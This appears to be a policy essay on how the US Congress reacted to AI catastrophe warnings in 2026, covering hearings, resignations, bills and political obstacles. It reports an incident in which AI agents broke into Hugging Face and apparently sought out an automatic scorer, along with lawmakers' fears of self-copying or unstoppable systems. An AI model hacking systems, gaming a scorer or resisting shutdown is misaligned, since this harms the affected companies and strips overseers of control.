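The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, explains AI risk to officials without asking them to sign anything. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is a short briefing book from a 2026 project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The book sets out three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it may lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but normal technology.

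The book then shows how each view would treat AI-assisted cyberattacks. Those who see AI as hype would call the danger overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology would expect defences to spread over a couple of decades and make the danger manageable. Those who expect superintelligence would worry that systems could soon carry out attacks beyond human control, and would want drastic regulation.

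FAS divides a risk into threat (who acts and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens when they do). This works well for a terrorist who uses AI but poorly for the support desk, where nobody means any harm. An official might write "none" under threat, and because security analysts often multiply the three scores, the risk would then be zero. The official would have to put the wrong goal under vulnerability, which covers technical faults in AI systems.

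Like Klyman and Piliero, the book contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, and it adds that AI's risks come from interactions between systems and institutions. FAS mentions that people might be unable to control self-improving AI systems, but does not explain why a system's goals could differ from what its developers intended.

Officials may get more use from the book's list of questions for anyone who proposes a policy. Two of the questions are what evidence would change the person's mind about a risk and whether that evidence will arrive in time to act. An official could ask both without knowing what a proxy objective is. Nobody has tested whether readers of the book make better decisions.

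### Policy for a catastrophe that nobody sees

In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the problem from a politician's point of view. He imagined a senior policymaker who wakes up to a war in Europe, a threat of inflation, worsening US-China relations, and secret reports of groups planning attacks. An earnest young expert then tells the policymaker that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the policymaker deals with it immediately.

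If a policymaker acts and no catastrophe happens, hardly anyone can tell whether the policy prevented a disaster or wasted money, as with nuclear deterrence. Most people had never heard of the danger, and most of those who had did not believe in it. The expert, meanwhile, will probably call the policy the bare minimum.

Clark's point would apply even to a policymaker who understood every step of the argument, so better explanations would not remove the difficulty. The difficulty is smaller when a measure is cheap. Congress supported the search for asteroids, for example, although voters would probably never see it prevent a collision. It is much harder to choose to slow down an industry in which companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

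### From a round table to a rush

Some American lawmakers were talking about catastrophe before the incidents of summer 2026. The news agency AP reports that a House subcommittee held a round table on AI with executives and academics in April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone there believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, said he did not think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits and feared a crisis in ten years.

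In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and investigators published their findings in late August. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with a bill requiring developers of powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. But Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until the second week of September many members of Congress had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. Their sources were lawmakers and aides in both parties.

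On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his shares in the company and that several current employees publicly agreed with him. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it within hours.

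Dozens of members of Congress called for action. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that one Democrat wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, while a Republican wanted a special session of Congress. Two senators, one from each party, demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. By 14 September, there were dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, proposing to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

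On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for members of both houses. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the speakers. Cotra had studied the Hugging Face agents' records, so she could have explained why they were so interested in the automatic scorer. We can't tell whether she did, because the meeting left no transcript (HuffPost Greece, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

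### Trump, Johnson and the race with China

President Trump told a reporter that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead that America would fail to "win AI". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate AI in an emergency session would lose the race to China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

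Neither man's remarks show whether he had understood the argument about misspecified goals. A politician could understand it, think the risk small and worry more about China. But those who argue for winning the race assume that whoever builds the most capable system will control it, and people worried about loss of control doubt that assumption.

Other Republicans were suspicious of the people giving the warnings. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz nevertheless called the subject "scary stuff" and supported work on a bill about catastrophic risks.

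### What moved lawmakers

The timing suggests that insiders influenced lawmakers most. Lawmakers had known about the Hugging Face attack for weeks, but the rush of proposals started within two days of Coxon's resignation. This may be partly because he gave up his shares. People often dismiss warnings from AI companies as advertising, and Coxon had little to gain from advertising without a stake in the company. García Martínez was already using earlier resignations to make this point to British parliamentarians in 2025.

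The timing is not conclusive, however, because the detailed reports on the attack had come out only two weeks before, Congress was returning from its summer break, and an election was eight weeks away. Without the attack, Coxon might have sounded like one more worried researcher. Senators' letters to OpenAI and the shutdown bill were both responses to the attack, which had given lawmakers something specific to investigate and try to prevent.

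Insiders also seem to have influenced Democrats more than Republicans. Sanders invited both parties to the private briefing, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report based on NBC News. Some Republicans may have stayed away because Sanders, the host, is a prominent left-winger.

Elections gave politicians another reason to act on AI, though perhaps not on extinction risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those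 afraid of losing control of AI.

There is little evidence that explanation persuaded Congress. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, but many members still equated AI with data centres in early September. The briefings may have prepared some offices to react quickly later. If ControlAI published the dates of its briefings, researchers could compare how briefed offices and others responded to Coxon. Offices that accept a briefing may already be more interested, so a fairer test would send the invitations in random order.

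### Do lawmakers talk about goals?

Public remarks suggest how some lawmakers imagine the danger. The table paraphrases six, from the April round table to a Senate speech by Sanders in December.

| Lawmaker | Concern | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| John McGuire, Republican | AI might stop American forces from killing because it judged this immoral | A machine overrules its owners |
| Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | AI could enable nuclear or biological threats | People misuse a tool |
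| Ted Lieu, Democrat | Humans must be able to turn off systems that go rogue | A system doesn't stop |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | Little time remains to control agents that have begun to copy themselves | Machines multiply |
| John Kennedy, Republican | AI could become a separate species superior to humans | A rival replaces us |
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Experts say that we cannot control the technology | Control fails, for a reason he leaves open |

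None of these six short remarks explains how a system could do harm by pursuing the objective its developers gave it. But Congress has 535 members, reporters chose most of the remarks, and politicians simplify when they speak in public, so some of these lawmakers, or others, may understand misspecified goals well.

Kennedy also said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously, a reason for acting that does not require such understanding. Sanger and Volz recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned similarly about terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon. Cheney, however, was responding to attacks that had killed thousands of Americans, and he worked for a president who wanted to act.

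Legislation can deal with wrong goals even when speeches do not. In early December three representatives released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. An injured company would not have to show that anyone meant harm, which suits the ticket story better than a search for a villain would. The draft is some evidence that its drafters had thought about systems that behave in ways nobody wanted. Liability would work for catastrophes only if it changed companies' behaviour in advance, since nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

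### Why alarm had not become law by December

In September, the House had only four more sitting days planned before the election, and Johnson used some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the break until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In the Senate, Kennedy tried to pass a separate shutdown bill quickly by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul blocked it, as any single senator can under that procedure.

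Members who wanted a law disagreed about its contents, so they had no agreed proposal when the chance to legislate came. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety audits, so politicians who preferred not to legislate could say that the government had acted.

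AI affects defence, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several lawmakers proposed a select committee to handle the subject in one place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor story reporting that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea after the election to protect their own powers. One senior Democrat told Solender that a select committee would be useful because having staff learn about AI in depth would be "a waste" when the committee could do it for them. The same person thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them.

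In the election on 3 November, the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take control on 3 January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to reach the president.

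By early December the proposals had become much more detailed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
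| Main requirement | Models must meet federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Support from both parties | Yes | No | Not formally |

Yet AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules, or whether the Senate needed a new committee. A spy scandal involving the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also took up much of their attention, though some senators used it to argue that technology companies cannot police themselves.

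The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let officials limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. It would give the government emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the new Congress passed it on its first day and Trump signed it at once, those measures would take effect in July 2028, about ten months after the deadline Hinton gave.
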